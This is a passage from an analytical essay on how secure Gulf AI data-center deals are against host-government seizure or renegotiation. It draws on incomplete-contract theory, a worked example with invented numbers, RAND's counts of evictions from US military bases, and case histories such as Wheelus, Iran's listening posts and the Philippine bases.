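The part of Cooley's argument that applies to data centers is the close tie between the deal and the ruler. Sheikh Tahnoon and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman stand behind G42 and Humain much as Marcos stood behind Subic Bay. But a data center brings no foreign soldiers, and most citizens will never see inside it, so an opposition would find it harder to campaign against. An ordinary succession within a ruling family is also safer for the deal than Cooley's cases of collapse, because the next ruler has the same reasons to keep it. In a democracy,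 a data center deal may be less protected than a base agreement if the legislature never voted on the data center.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

No contract covers everything that might happen over ten or twenty years. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, argues that owning an asset means having the residual control right over it, which is the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover.

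Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The contract requires pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The contract may allow the mine's owner to supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the owner can demand a high price to switch to low-ash coal. The plant's owner has to pay, because bringing coal from another mine would cost even more. Economists call this a hold-up.

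A power company that expects to depend on one coal mine may buy the mine, which gives it the right to decide which coal to dig. It may instead build between several mines and accept higher transport costs. An AI company can't buy a host state, but it can spread its compute over several countries.

Cooley and Spruyt, in *Contracting States*, apply the idea to agreements in which governments share or transfer sovereign powers and leave some of the terms vague on purpose. The theory separates the right to use an asset from the right to control it, and both from the leftover right to decide whatever the agreement omits. Spruyt, in *Patterns of Regional Integration in Europe and North America*, derives several predictions:

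- When the parties renegotiate, the holder of the leftover rights bargains hard and has an advantage that doesn't depend on its military or economic power.
- That holder also has the harder job of persuading others to sign, because they can see what it might do later.
- An incomplete agreement lasts while institutions lock in the gains that both sides make from it, or while the parties have no other partner to turn to.

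Military bases show the first of these. The visiting state has the right to use the land and the host keeps all other rights, which has helped much weaker countries win large concessions from the United States. The third helps explain why Uzbekistan evicted American forces from its Karshi-Khanabad air base in 2005. Russia had signaled that it would offer security ties with less interference in Uzbek affairs, so the government could do without the Americans.

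The rights to decide matters that the deal leaves open are split among three parties. The host government decides who may enter the country, whether the power stays on and what its police may do on the site. The exporting government decides whether new chips, and many repairs and software updates, may come in. The operator decides most daily matters, and Richardson and colleagues point out that an American operator gives the U.S. government a means of regulating chips already installed abroad. The host could respond by replacing the operator. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that the Emirati and Saudi projects differ in how much operational control the United States has and how much sovereignty the host keeps.

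Sources differ on whether China could be one of the other partners Spruyt discusses. In 2025 Just Security judged that China could not supply an alternative on this scale. The chipmaker SMIC was on course to make about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips that year, too few even for Chinese demand. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* calls China a viable alternative for the Gulf in AI platforms and infrastructure, with less advanced chips but looser export rules and the leading open models. The Middle East Institute also describes a route through Beijing, though a longer and more complicated one. If Chinese exports grow, the American deals will become less secure even if nothing changes in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

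### What changes when the asset is chips

How fast chips lose value is in dispute. Large technology companies write them off over five or six years, but Brightman, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), puts their economic life at about three. On Brightman's figures, an Nvidia H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. But in November 2026, Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* reported that rents for the H100, a 2022 design, had risen by nearly 60 percent in a year, perhaps because credit was tight. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* instead describes a sudden surplus. The usual assumption that chips lose value evenly is therefore only a rough guide.

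Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that an old chip becomes worthless when its power and cooling cost more than buyers will pay for its output. This happens later in a country with cheap electricity, so a Gulf government could get more years out of seized chips than an American company could.

Seized chips also need parts, software and eventually successors from abroad, though parts may be the smallest problem. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses one research cluster's records to calculate that technicians replaced only 0.36 percent of its A100 chips and 0.82 percent of its H100s a year. Nvidia kept supporting one chip generation in its software for eight years. A seized site might therefore run for years with few spares, although the newest systems are more complicated and a remote shutdown might stop them sooner. Foreign engineers would be harder to replace than parts,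 and the next generation of chips would be hardest to get. Hart notes that buying a coal mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, and the same applies to seizing a data center.

Unlike a mine, chips can also be moved out of the country. When Canada introduced its National Energy Program in the 1980s, foreign oil companies defeated it by moving their rigs abroad, canceling investments and enlisting the US government. An operator that feared a seizure might ship its chips home, but it would need somewhere to put them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) stresses that compute can't move freely without power, cooling and networks, and many companies came to the Gulf because power was short elsewhere. The host also controls the airport, so it could block the shipment.

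A host government that seized a data center could also sell the chips abroad. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million a server, five to six times the American price. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that even five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China by June 2026, to as much as $82,000.

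### An illustrative example

An example with invented numbers shows how these forces interact. A campus costs $30 billion, of which $20 billion is chips. That share is plausible, since servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership of a one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The owner writes the chips off evenly over five years. If the host seizes them, it can use half of their remaining value, and cooperation ends for good. The example leaves out the other $10 billion, which is in buildings and power equipment that stay in the country either way.

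Cooperation is worth $1.5 billion a year to the host. A ruler values next year's money at a fraction *d* of this year's, the following year's at *d* × *d*, and so on. If the deal would otherwise last indefinitely, with the owner replacing the chips as they wear out, the future payments are worth 1.5 × *d* / (1 − *d*) billion dollars today. A secure ruler with *d* = 0.9 values them at $13.5 billion, while an insecure one with *d* = 0.6 values them at $2.25 billion. The insecure ruler can be as patient as the secure one and still have *d* = 0.6 if they see a one-in-three chance of losing power each year, because 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6.

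| Years after the chips arrive | Remaining value of chips | Gain from seizure | Secure ruler ($13.5 billion from cooperation) | Insecure ruler ($2.25 billion from cooperation) | Seizure pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16 billion | $8 billion | Keeps the deal | Seizes | 0.84 |
| 2 | $12 billion | $6 billion | Keeps the deal | Seizes | 0.80 |
| 3 | $8 billion | $4 billion | Keeps the deal | Seizes | 0.73 |
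| 4 | $4 billion | $2 billion | Keeps the deal | Keeps the deal | 0.57 |

This reverses Vernon's timing. The danger of seizure is greatest just after the chips arrive and shrinks each year, whereas a mine becomes more tempting to seize as the investor puts more money into it and local engineers learn to run it. But the safety reached by year four lasts only until new chips arrive. If the owner will deliver a new $20 billion fleet a year later, the insecure ruler does better to wait, collect another $1.5 billion and then seize the new chips, which are worth $10 billion to the host. That plan is worth $6.9 billion in year four, and an owner who foresees it won't send the new fleet.

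**A halt in new chips.** The table assumes that a seizure ends the supply, but Washington might halt it first for its own reasons. If it does so after two years and the host's income stops when the chips wear out, three more years of cooperation are worth $3.7 billion to the secure ruler, less than the $6 billion from seizure. The threat of a halt gives the host a reason to keep the deal, but that reason disappears once Washington halts supply. Cutting off software and parts after a seizure could still deter the insecure ruler in year two, but only if it left the host able to use less than about a fifth of the chips' value.

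An immediate penalty of more than $3.75 billion would also deter the insecure ruler in year two. If the ruler expected to pay three years later, after arbitration, the penalty would have to exceed $17 billion, and arbitrators are unlikely to award that much for chips worth $12 billion. Freezing the host's foreign assets would work faster, and Gulf sovereign wealth funds hold many such assets.

**Regular renewal.** If the owner replaces a fifth of the chips every year, the fleet a ruler could seize is always worth between $4 billion and $6 billion, instead of swinging between $2 billion and $10 billion. This would deter a ruler with a *d* between 0.80 and 0.87, who would seize an entirely new fleet but not a mixed one. It would not change the decision of the secure ruler, or of the insecure one, for whom seizure is always worth more than cooperation.

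The conclusion that a secure ruler would not seize the chips assumes that a seizer could get only half their value. In year two, seizure would become worthwhile if the host could get more than 112 percent of the chips' remaining value, and Chinese buyers have paid several times the American price for smuggled servers. Those sales involved small numbers, and selling many seized servers at once would push prices down. Even so, resale is probably a stronger reason for a secure ruler to seize the chips than any use the host could make of them itself.

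### Prestige, survival and leverage

Rulers want to stay in power as well as to earn revenue. Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, received $15 million for the use of the Karshi-Khanabad air base, and in 2002 the United States also gave his army and security services about $200 million in equipment and aid. In May 2005 his forces fired on demonstrators in the city of Andijon, and human rights groups estimated that they had killed 700 to 800 people. The United States supported an international inquiry, and in July it backed a UN airlift of Uzbek refugees that his government opposed. Karimov then used a clause in the agreement to order the Americans out within 180 days. Cooley thinks the eviction pleased Moscow and Beijing and may have helped Karimov rally support at home. Weighing the benefits of breaking a deal against the losses is of little use when a ruler feels in danger, because any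 decision can be explained after the fact by assigning a large enough value to survival.

Prestige can lead a government to keep a deal or to break it. A ruler who has made AI a national project may keep an unprofitable campus running for years, while a successor may want to show independence by closing it. Closing the campus would destroy the value that the ruler in the example wants to capture.

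A host may more often use the threat of seizure than carry it out. In the example, a secure ruler who used the threat to raise the host's income from $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year would have a deal worth $18 billion, compared with $6 billion from seizure. Portugal used access to its bases in the Azores in a similar way. In 1961 the United States backed a UN resolution that called for reform in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. Portugal's dictator, António de Oliveira Salazar, threatened to restrict American access to the bases, and early the next year the Kennedy administration changed its position. Portugal then kept the status of the bases unsettled through the rest of the 1960s.

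A host government could renew a data center's power contracts or its engineers' visas for only a few months at a time. The site would keep running, so records of expropriation would probably not include the case.

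## What the record of military base agreements shows

Host governments have changed or ended American basing agreements often enough since the 1950s for researchers to count the cases. The most complete count is in *Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh 2016), a RAND Corporation study for the U.S. Air Force. Its data cover only American basing and end in 2014, but they are still the closest thing to a measured failure rate for one country's strategic assets in another.

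Countries that host bases resemble those that host data centers more in their motives than in their bargaining. Both want something in return, but most base hosts were renting out land that the United States badly wanted, so they could ask for more money. The Gulf states are trying to buy scarce chips, and either side can raise its price. Basing agreements are also contracts between governments, which often publish or later declassify them. A similar count of changes to data center deals would miss most of them, because the terms of projects like Stargate UAE are in private contracts.

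### How the count works

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh considered counting protests, hostile speeches by officials, or actions by legislators and courts. They rejected all of these because opposition to a base doesn't show that the guest lost anything. Instead they looked for changes in the agreements themselves between 1950 and 2014, and recorded three kinds of "challenge": an eviction, a restriction or an increase in payment. A restriction could do any of the following:

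- require the United States to consult the host or get its approval before changing its forces or using a base for certain operations
- shorten the lease
- give the host more legal authority over the bases or the troops
- ban certain forces or activities
- cut the number of bases, troops or aircraft

They included only changes that were at least partly involuntary, so a base that Washington closed to save money does not appear.

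The study found 57 restrictions, 38 increases in payment and 17 evictions, a total of 112 challenges. In 18 cases the United States paid more for fewer rights. The total counts each of these cases twice, so there were about 94 separate events. The evictions in the table below are sorted by the dates in the study.

| Period | Challenges | Challenges per year | Of which evictions |
|---|---|---|---|
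| 1954–1969 | 36 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 1970–1990 | 49 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 1991–2000 | 8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2001–2014 | 19 | 1.4 | 5 |

In the first period, hosts were revising the very generous terms the United States had obtained after the Second World War, and newly independent countries were revising agreements their colonial rulers had made. In the second, five hosts (the Philippines, Greece, Turkey, Spain and Portugal) accounted for 33 of the 49 challenges, mostly in repeated negotiations over money. Challenges fell in the 1990s because Washington was paying less for bases and several of the difficult hosts had become stable democracies. They rose again after 2001, when the United States needed bases in Central Asia and the Horn of Africa for its war on terrorism.

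Pettyjohn and Kavanagh conclude that people have exaggerated the problem of challenges to U.S. bases abroad, and that these challenges have declined since a peak late in the Cold War. However, there were no more challenges per year during that peak than in the period before it. Challenges did become less common after the peak, but the United States also had far fewer bases, so the risk to each one may not have fallen much.

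Evictions have not followed the same trend. Their share of challenges rose from 12 percent before 1991 to 26 percent afterwards. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh suggest that newer agreements already contain tight limits, so an unhappy host can do little except ask US forces to leave. If that is right, the vagueness of the Gulf data center deals could help them last, because a government that can still demand more of the compute, or more control over who uses it, has options short of ending the deal.

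### Checking the evictions

The study's text reports 17 evictions, but its breakdown adds up to 16, with nine between 1962 and 1979 and seven since the 1990s. Its chart lists 17 evictions by 16 countries, with Saudi Arabia appearing twice. By the study's dates, ten belong to the earlier period (Saudi Arabia, Morocco, France, Pakistan, Libya, Thailand, Turkey, Ethiopia, Barbados and Iran) and seven to the later one (the Philippines, Panama, Saudi Arabia again, Uzbekistan, Ecuador, Iraq and Kyrgyzstan). The total is therefore right, and the "nine" should be ten. The appendix, which lists the events one by one, has no entry for Ecuador and so supports only 16.

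Two of the 17 are doubtful for another reason. The study counts Saudi Arabia in 2003 as an eviction, but according to one of its notes, the United States decided to leave because of growing restrictions. It also counts Turkey in 1975, but its appendix records new terms with Turkey in 1976 and 1978, so the Americans can't have lost all their basing rights. If eviction means the complete withdrawal of those rights, 15 may be a better figure.

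Several evictions were also temporary. American forces were back in Saudi Arabia by 1990 and had a new arrangement with the Philippines within about a decade of leaving. This is less reassuring for AI companies, because regaining a site would not undo any copying of model weights.

### Two risk factors

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh use two features of a host to predict how reliable it will be, one of which is its regime. They rate consolidated democracies, where elections and institutions are firmly established, as low risk. New or incomplete democracies, which they call "democratizing", are medium risk, and authoritarian states are high risk. They base these ratings on data from Freedom House, an American organization that classes countries as free, partly free or not free.

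The other feature is the host's main reason for accepting the base. If the reason is payment, in rent, aid or arms, the study rates the risk as high. Such a host benefits from stressing how unpopular the base is, because this raises the price, and it prefers short contracts that it can soon renegotiate. If the reason is a shared threat, the risk is medium, since the host will want the base for as long as it fears the same enemy. The risk is lowest in a lasting partnership, where the host's political elite has come to see the American presence as good in itself, even after the original reason has gone. Every lasting partner in the study is a consolidated democracy.

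A host's overall risk is the higher of its two ratings. A partly free country that is mainly interested in payment is rated medium for regime and high for motive, so its overall risk is high.

The study doesn't calculate how often each type of host evicted the Americans. But it does give examples of each, with the years they hosted American forces, and marks those that revoked all access. Adding up these years gives a rough rate:

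| Regime | Lasting partnership | Shared threat | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated democracy | 0 evictions in 90 years | 1 in 82 | 1 in 16 |
| Democratizing | No cases | 1 in 50 | 3 in 87 |
| Authoritarian | No cases | 1 in 145 | 5 in 103 |

These figures are fragile because the cases are examples and leave out many hosts, including four of the 17 evictions. Including Saudi Arabia in 2003 would add one to the shared-threat figure for authoritarian states.

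The motives are also a matter of judgment. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh could find no measure that identified them, so they inferred each one from the historical record. This risks circular reasoning, because a host that keeps asking for more money looks like one that cares mainly about payment, and those requests then count as challenges. Evictions are less prone to this problem than the other two kinds of challenge, but a researcher who knows that a host evicted the Americans may still be less inclined to describe the relationship as one of shared purpose.

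### Where the Gulf states belong

The study classifies the UAE and Bahrain as authoritarian hosts with a shared threat, along with Singapore, Saudi Arabia from 1990 to 2003, and Iran from 1950 to 1979. Their overall risk is high, which is the best rating an authoritarian state can get under the worse-score rule. The UAE gets the same score as Djibouti, which hosts Americans mainly for money.

The rough rates suggest that the rule is too blunt. Authoritarian hosts that wanted payment evicted the Americans at about 5 percent a year, compared with about 1 percent for those that shared a threat with the United States. Over ten years, the first rate implies a 39 percent chance of eviction and the second about 7 percent, or 13 percent if Saudi Arabia in 2003 counts. But the second rate is based on only one eviction in 145 years, so the true rate could be nearly 4 percent a year, and the gap between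 the two groups could be small.

Iran shows how a host can leave the low-rate group. The Shah shared Washington's fear of the Soviet Union for almost three decades, when Iran would have looked like one of the safest authoritarian hosts. Then the revolution replaced his government, and the arrangement lost the shared fear that had made it work. A shared threat can discourage a ruler from abandoning a deal, but it does much less to protect the deal once that ruler loses power.

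Nobody appears to have applied these categories to compute, so it is uncertain whether an AI deal would move the UAE towards the payment group, but there are good reasons to think it would. The UAE gets chips, the United States gets investment, and neither benefit depends on a common enemy. G42's import permission lasts only 270 days, and short terms are typical of relationships based on payment, though here the guest's government set the term. Frank Nash, a defense official under President Eisenhower, observed that when one host got a better deal, other hosts soon heard of it and made similar demands. Saudi Arabia, which still needs individual licenses, could easily ask for what the UAE got in July 2026.

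On the other hand, the UAE hosted American forces because of shared threats long before it wanted Nvidia's chips, and the Commerce Department cited the country's support for the campaign against Iran when it eased the export rules. A government with two reasons to cooperate should be less likely to withdraw than one with a single reason. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh record only the main motive, so this can't be tested with their data.

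The most likely result is a data center deal based on payment between governments whose wider relationship is based on a shared threat. The bases might then survive a quarrel that ends the supply of chips. But either government could also use the bases as leverage in a dispute over compute.

### Dictatorships or new democracies

Cooley's theory of contractual credibility predicts that mature democracies make the best hosts. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh agree in their RAND study, which Cooley helped review, but they disagree with him about which hosts are worst. Cooley thinks democratizing states are, partly because their new legislatures and courts want to assert themselves. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh rank dictatorships last, for much the same reasons that Cooley distrusts dictatorships. They think the trouble in a new democracy is fairly short and may end in a better agreement.

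Part of the disagreement is over the term "democratizing." RAND researchers point out that some of the countries Cooley describes this way were still democratizing decades after the old regime ended. They keep the term but apply it to any democracy that is not yet consolidated.

The examples don't support ranking dictatorships below new democracies on evictions. Authoritarian hosts evicted American forces six times in 248 country-years, or seven if Saudi Arabia in 2003 is counted, a rate of 2.4 to 2.8 percent a year. Democratizing hosts did so four times in 137 country-years, or 2.9 percent a year. A complete list would probably lower the rate for dictatorships. The examples leave out Franco's Spain and South Korea's military governments, which hosted American forces for decades without evicting them, though they also omit Morocco, which did evict them.

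The two kinds of host seem to cause different kinds of trouble. Most of the five countries behind the challenges of 1970 to 1990 were new democracies for much of that time, and they mainly demanded more money and tighter terms. Democratic politicians who campaigned against the bases often became more moderate in office, where they had to weigh losing income and protection.

Libya, Ethiopia and Iran account for much of the remaining disagreement. All three evicted the Americans after the fall of the ruler who had let them in. The RAND study attributes these evictions to dictatorship, but the change of regime could equally explain them. The RAND approach is more useful to a company deciding whether to build in a monarchy, because anyone who signs with a dictator also takes on the risk of the next regime. But in the other five evictions by authoritarian states (Saudi Arabia twice, Morocco, Pakistan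 and Uzbekistan), the regime survived and stopped wanting the Americans there.

### Permission to use a base in a crisis

A host can keep a basing agreement and still refuse to let the guest use the base in a war. In 1986, Spain hosted several American air bases but would not let American bombers cross its airspace to attack Libya. Data centers could face the same problem if, for example, a host let a site keep running but objected to the American armed forces using it in a conflict with one of the host's neighbors.

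Pettyjohn and Kavanagh built a second dataset to find out how common such refusals are. It contains 1,126 formal American requests to use foreign territory or airspace for particular operations between 1945 and 2013. Hosts approved 1,014 of them (90 percent) in full, restricted 57 and refused 55.

The average hides big differences between operations:

| Type of operation | Requests | Approved in full |
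|---|---|---|
| Major combat | 124 | 77% |
| Limited punitive strikes | 33 | 55% |
| All others | 969 | 93% |

More than 300 of the approvals were for disaster relief or humanitarian aid, which few governments would refuse. Hosts approved 73 percent of requests for combat and strikes combined. They were more wary of limited strikes than of major wars, probably because a small strike angers the enemy without weakening it, and the host is close enough for the enemy to retaliate.

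Having large permanent bases in a country did not raise the chance of approval, though hosts with such bases were about twice as likely to admit combat forces once they had agreed to help. The host's motive was a better predictor. Lasting partners gave full approval 97 percent of the time, countries with no basing relationship 91 percent, and hosts motivated by payment 81 percent. The odds of full approval in Southwest Asia, which includes the Gulf, were less than half those in most other regions.

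The 90 percent figure is also too high because it leaves out requests that officials never made. In 1964 American planners wanted to launch a hostage rescue in the Congo from Wheelus Air Base in Libya, which already had the fuel and equipment they needed. The State Department stopped them from asking because it feared losing the base in talks then under way. Two years later Washington considered stationing B-52 bombers in the Philippines for the Vietnam War but dropped the idea, partly because officials expected a long fight in the Philippine Congress and a high price. When officials sound out a government in private and get a discouraging reply, there is also no formal refusal to count. The RAND study found self-censorship of this kind in its case studies but judged it fairly rare.

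Another bias works in the opposite direction. Histories of military operations often mention permission to cross a country's airspace only when there was a problem, so many easy approvals are probably missing. The tests gave similar results with and without the airspace cases. A few hosts also appear several times for the same operation. During the American intervention in Lebanon in 1958, Greece, Austria and Israel changed their answers ten times between them.

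A host's refusal does not always prevent the use of a base. In 1975 the United States used Thai air bases to rescue the crew of the merchant ship *Mayaguez* after Thailand's prime minister had forbidden it. The operation freed the crew, but it also turned Thai opinion against the American presence, and the last troops left the following year. An American company running a data center could likewise continue work that the host had banned, at least for a time. It would take a bigger risk than the Air Force did, because the host could arrest its staff or cut off the power.

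During the Iran war of 2026, several NATO allies, including Spain, restricted American use of bases on their territory, according to Inkstick's *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?* The RAND study classes Spain as a lasting partner, its best category, and reports that all of Spain's earlier refusals and restrictions came before 1991. Even that category therefore does not guarantee help in an unpopular war. *Access Denied?* (Ellinger and Landgraf, 2024) discusses how leaders of non-aligned countries weigh regime survival, economic cost and possible retaliation in such decisions. A Gulf ruler would have to consider all three before letting a site on his territory support an attack on Iran.

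### Other counts, and the years since 2014

*The Politics of Foreign Military Bases* (J. Wellington Brown, 2020) uses statistics from 1985 to 2015 to study how threats to the host affect American military access, which the RAND study leaves out. External threats increased access the most. Low-intensity revolutionary movements tended to reduce it, even though a government facing one might be expected to want protection. Brown argues that this is because foreign troops make a government look dependent just when it needs to look legitimate.

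These results fit the UAE today, which has a dangerous neighbor and no strong revolutionary movement. They also suggest that trouble could begin before a regime falls, if a nervous government tried to win support by restricting the foreigners.

Most research on bases starts with existing agreements, so it misses the negotiations that failed. Jonathan Brown's *The Sound of Silence* (2012) covers 218 rounds of negotiation over American bases between 1939 and 1971, which produced 59 agreements. Hosts that acknowledged the talks in public gained bargaining power but became less likely to reach a deal. In the early 1950s Denmark negotiated openly, came under Soviet pressure, and failed to reach an agreement, while Norway negotiated in secret and reached one. The Gulf governments have combined the two approaches by celebrating their AI deals in public and keeping the terms private. That makes it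 easier to agree and, later, to change the terms quietly.

Calder is more pessimistic than the RAND study about the future of American bases. In 2007 he argued that they were becoming harder to sustain politically, and noted that Russia, Britain and France had by then lost most of their global base networks. Those losses help correct for data that cover only the United States, the strongest country in the world throughout the period. Hosts may have tolerated the United States because of its power, and the record might be worse for a weaker guest, or for the United States in a weaker position.

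Calder and the RAND study also seem to disagree about money. Calder finds that bases are hard to keep without large payments, while the RAND study finds that hosts who want payment are the least reliable. Both can be right if the United States pays most where the host has no other reason to cooperate. Larger payments would then be a result of a weak relationship, and cutting them would not strengthen it.

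Another gap is the bases that the United States gave up without resisting. *The withdrawal will not be televised* covers what it calls "cordial" withdrawals between 1958 and 2020, which two partner states arrange in peacetime. It counts a withdrawal from Iraq as cordial, whereas the RAND study lists Iraq in 2011 as an eviction. If both mean the same event, researchers can disagree about whether a guest chose to leave or was told to, even when the facts are public. Data center deals will be harder to classify, because a company that fears a seizure can call its departure a business decision.

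The RAND count also ends too early to include some important cases. In March 2024 Niger's military government, which had taken power in a coup eight months earlier, revoked its military agreement with the United States. American forces left by September and gave up a drone base that had cost about $100 million to build.

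## What happened to foreign bases when governments fell

Niger's generals revoked the country's military agreement with the United States eight months after their coup. Other new governments have ordered foreign forces out within weeks, waited years to do so, or let them stay. Some rulers have ordered them out without any change of government. Counts of basing agreements leave out how long the forces had to leave and what they left behind, both of which would matter a great deal to the owner of a data center.

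### Libya: a coup near the end of a lease

The U.S. Air Force used Wheelus Air Base, near Tripoli, under a 1954 agreement that ran until December 24, 1970, according to a 1957 government paper in Fredsakademiet's *Libya During the Cold War*. Libya's king did not want to renew it, and by the mid-1960s his government was pressing the United States to promise to leave before 1971. A White House aide wrote in a memo, later published by the State Department, that it was wiser to bargain early than to be "thrown out standing on our treaty right". *Anglo-Libyan Relations 1964-1970* (Straw, 2010) recounts that Libya also asked Britain in 1967 to withdraw its forces. When the Libyan parliament called for the removal of all foreign bases, the Air Force began spending less on maintenance and looking for other sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

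Army officers led by Muammar al-Qaddafi overthrew Libya's king on September 1, 1969. On October 30 the new foreign minister gave the American ambassador a note asking for urgent talks on evacuating the American base. The State Department's *Telegram 1134 From the Embassy Office in Benghazi* (1969) records his argument that military bases did not help countries get along and that this one had already caused trouble, including two cases in which American employees had smuggled Libyans out of the country. He understood the agreement's termination terms but wanted the United States to agree to leave earlier.

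Washington agreed in December to leave Wheelus Air Base in Libya by the end of June. *Conclusion of Agreement Regarding Wheelus*, a memo by Newsom, the assistant secretary of state for African affairs, gives the reasons for not resisting. The new regime looked likely to last, refusing would sour relations with it, and the British had already agreed to go by March 31. The memo also mentions Egypt's influence. About 1,000 Egyptian soldiers had been in Libya for a week, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser was about to visit.

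The Americans handed over Wheelus Air Force Base to Libya on June 11, 1970, nine months after the coup and about six months before their rights would have run out, so the coup explains less of this loss than people usually suppose. The State Department's *Wheelus Air Force Base Closure* (1970) lists what each side ended up with. Libya cooperated throughout and got the buildings for free, as the agreement provided. They had cost $77 million and were worth $43 million after depreciation. The Air Force took away equipment worth $21 million, sold Libya less than $2 million of other equipment and fuel, and moved its gunnery training mainly to Spain and Turkey.

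The dispute that followed resembles one over chip exports. American officials had hoped that leaving amicably would give them some leverage over the new government. They kept helping Libya get spare parts for arms it had bought before the coup, but were reluctant to approve new fighters and transport planes. Libya then asked the American military liaison staff to leave. Withholding new equipment had little effect because Libya could buy it elsewhere, and was already buying Mirage jets from France.

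### Iran: equipment left running

The CIA had two listening posts in northern Iran that tracked Soviet missile tests, one at Behshahr near the Caspian Sea and one on a mountaintop near Kabkan. It lost both soon after the Shah left Iran on January 16, 1979, although nobody had canceled an agreement. The technicians abandoned Behshahr on January 31. The staff at Kabkan got out in late February, after revolutionaries had held them captive for a time.

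A *Washington Post* report from that May, reprinted in FAS's *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024), describes Behshahr after the Americans had left. The machinery was still running behind locked doors, and about 50 Iranian airmen guarded the site under orders to keep everything working until the two governments decided what to do with it. Clothes remained in the Americans' houses, and six unused metal drums for destroying documents stood beside the radar dome. A source told the paper that the secret cryptographic equipment had been "taken care of", but the reporter couldn't establish whether classified manuals remained.

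Losing its monitoring posts in Iran hurt the United States at once. The CIA's director said the loss had impaired American monitoring of the Soviet Union, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts*, and Time's *Spies in the Sky* blamed it for the Senate's doubts about verifying a new arms treaty. Iran gained more slowly because it lacked the technicians to run the posts. Satellite images show dish antennas that it later installed at Behshahr and new construction at Kabkan in 2024. Iran never displayed the captured equipment, even for propaganda, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*, which misdates the revolution by a year.

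A seized data center would be useful much sooner, because its chips are commercial products and its local staff would already know how to run them. The unused drums also illustrate a risk with model weights, which can be deleted quickly, but only if somebody gives the order before losing access to the site.

### The Philippines: six years and a vote

Ferdinand Marcos, a pro-American dictator, cut back American rights at the Philippine bases while he was still in power. In 1979 he obtained a review of the bases agreement every five years, Philippine commanders for the bases, and Philippine control of their outer security. The United States also gave back 92 percent of the land at Clark Air Base and 60 percent at Subic Bay. Brown and Dulay (2020), in *Barracks and barricades*, point out that he had turned down about twice as much money three years earlier, so he wanted more than higher rent.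 He told the legislature that the new terms completed the liberation of the Philippines.

Ferdinand Marcos fled the Philippines in February 1986. His successor, Corazon Aquino, had signed a statement calling for the Americans to go, yet she kept the bases. A commission she appointed wrote a constitution that banned foreign bases after 1991 unless the Senate approved a new treaty. In 1991 her government signed one, under which the Americans would have withdrawn gradually over ten years while continuing to pay aid. The treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate and got 11 of 23 votes. The senators who opposed it mainly cited sovereignty. The government gave the Americans until the end of 1992 to leave, and the last of them left Subic Bay that November, almost seven years after Marcos fled.

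Brown and Dulay think domestic threats to the government explain these turns. When the communist insurgency was weak, Marcos gained by looking independent. By 1983 the insurgency was strong, and he renewed the agreement in less than two months. Aquino faced the insurgents and a series of military coup attempts, during one of which American jets flew over rebel camps. By 1991 the insurgency had faded, and no coup threatened the senators personally.

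The explanation fits well, but it rests on one country whose history the researchers knew in advance. Other factors also worked against the bases in 1991. The Cold War had ended, a volcanic eruption had buried Clark in ash, and the Americans had offered $203 million a year against Manila's initial request for $825 million. The constitution also mattered independently, because it forced a vote that year. Without it, Aquino could probably have kept the bases open by executive agreement.

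### Spain, Greece and South Korea: new terms

Three other dictatorships gave way to democracies that kept their American bases, though each changed the terms.

Francisco Franco signed Spain's first basing agreement with the United States in 1953 in return for $226 million in aid. After he died in 1975, Spanish politicians accused Washington of having propped him up. A 1976 treaty required American nuclear submarines to leave the base at Rota by 1979. Cooley notes that the Socialists, who came to power in 1982, refused to extend American use of Torrejón, the air base outside Madrid. In 1988 the United States agreed to remove its 72 fighters from Torrejón within three years, but it kept Rota and Morón, which it still uses.

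Greece's military junta collapsed in July 1974, after its coup in Cyprus provoked a Turkish invasion. Many Greeks blamed Washington for supporting the junta and for failing to stop Turkey. The new government pulled out of NATO's military command and ended an arrangement for basing American destroyers at a port near Athens. Andreas Papandreou won the 1981 election on a promise to remove the American bases, but in 1983 he signed an agreement that kept them for at least five years, which he presented to voters as a timetable for closure. The United States closed two of its main bases around 1990, largely to save money, and kept Souda Bay on Crete.

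South Korea's military-backed government conceded free presidential elections in 1987. In the following years South Korea obtained command of its own forces in peacetime, more legal authority over American soldiers, and a promise to move the American headquarters out of central Seoul. It also began paying part of the cost of the American troops. Roh Moo-hyun, who won the presidency in 2002 amid protests against the American presence, sent South Korean soldiers to Iraq.

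All three governments needed the United States or its allies, South Korea for protection from the North, and Spain and Greece for a secure place in Western Europe. They also won concessions that voters could see, and the process took years, which gave the United States time to plan. In the closest equivalent for a data center, a new government would demand a larger share of the compute, a local director or an end to certain uses. The operator would probably accept all of these demands rather than give up the site.

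### Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan: the same ruler

Two evictions happened without a change of ruler. In the first, Saudi Arabia announced in March 1961 that it would not renew the American lease on Dhahran airfield, which expired in April 1962. Saudi officials cited American support for Israel. Historians also stress pressure from Nasser, whose radio stations attacked the kingdom for sheltering foreign troops. The Americans had a year to leave and did so on time.

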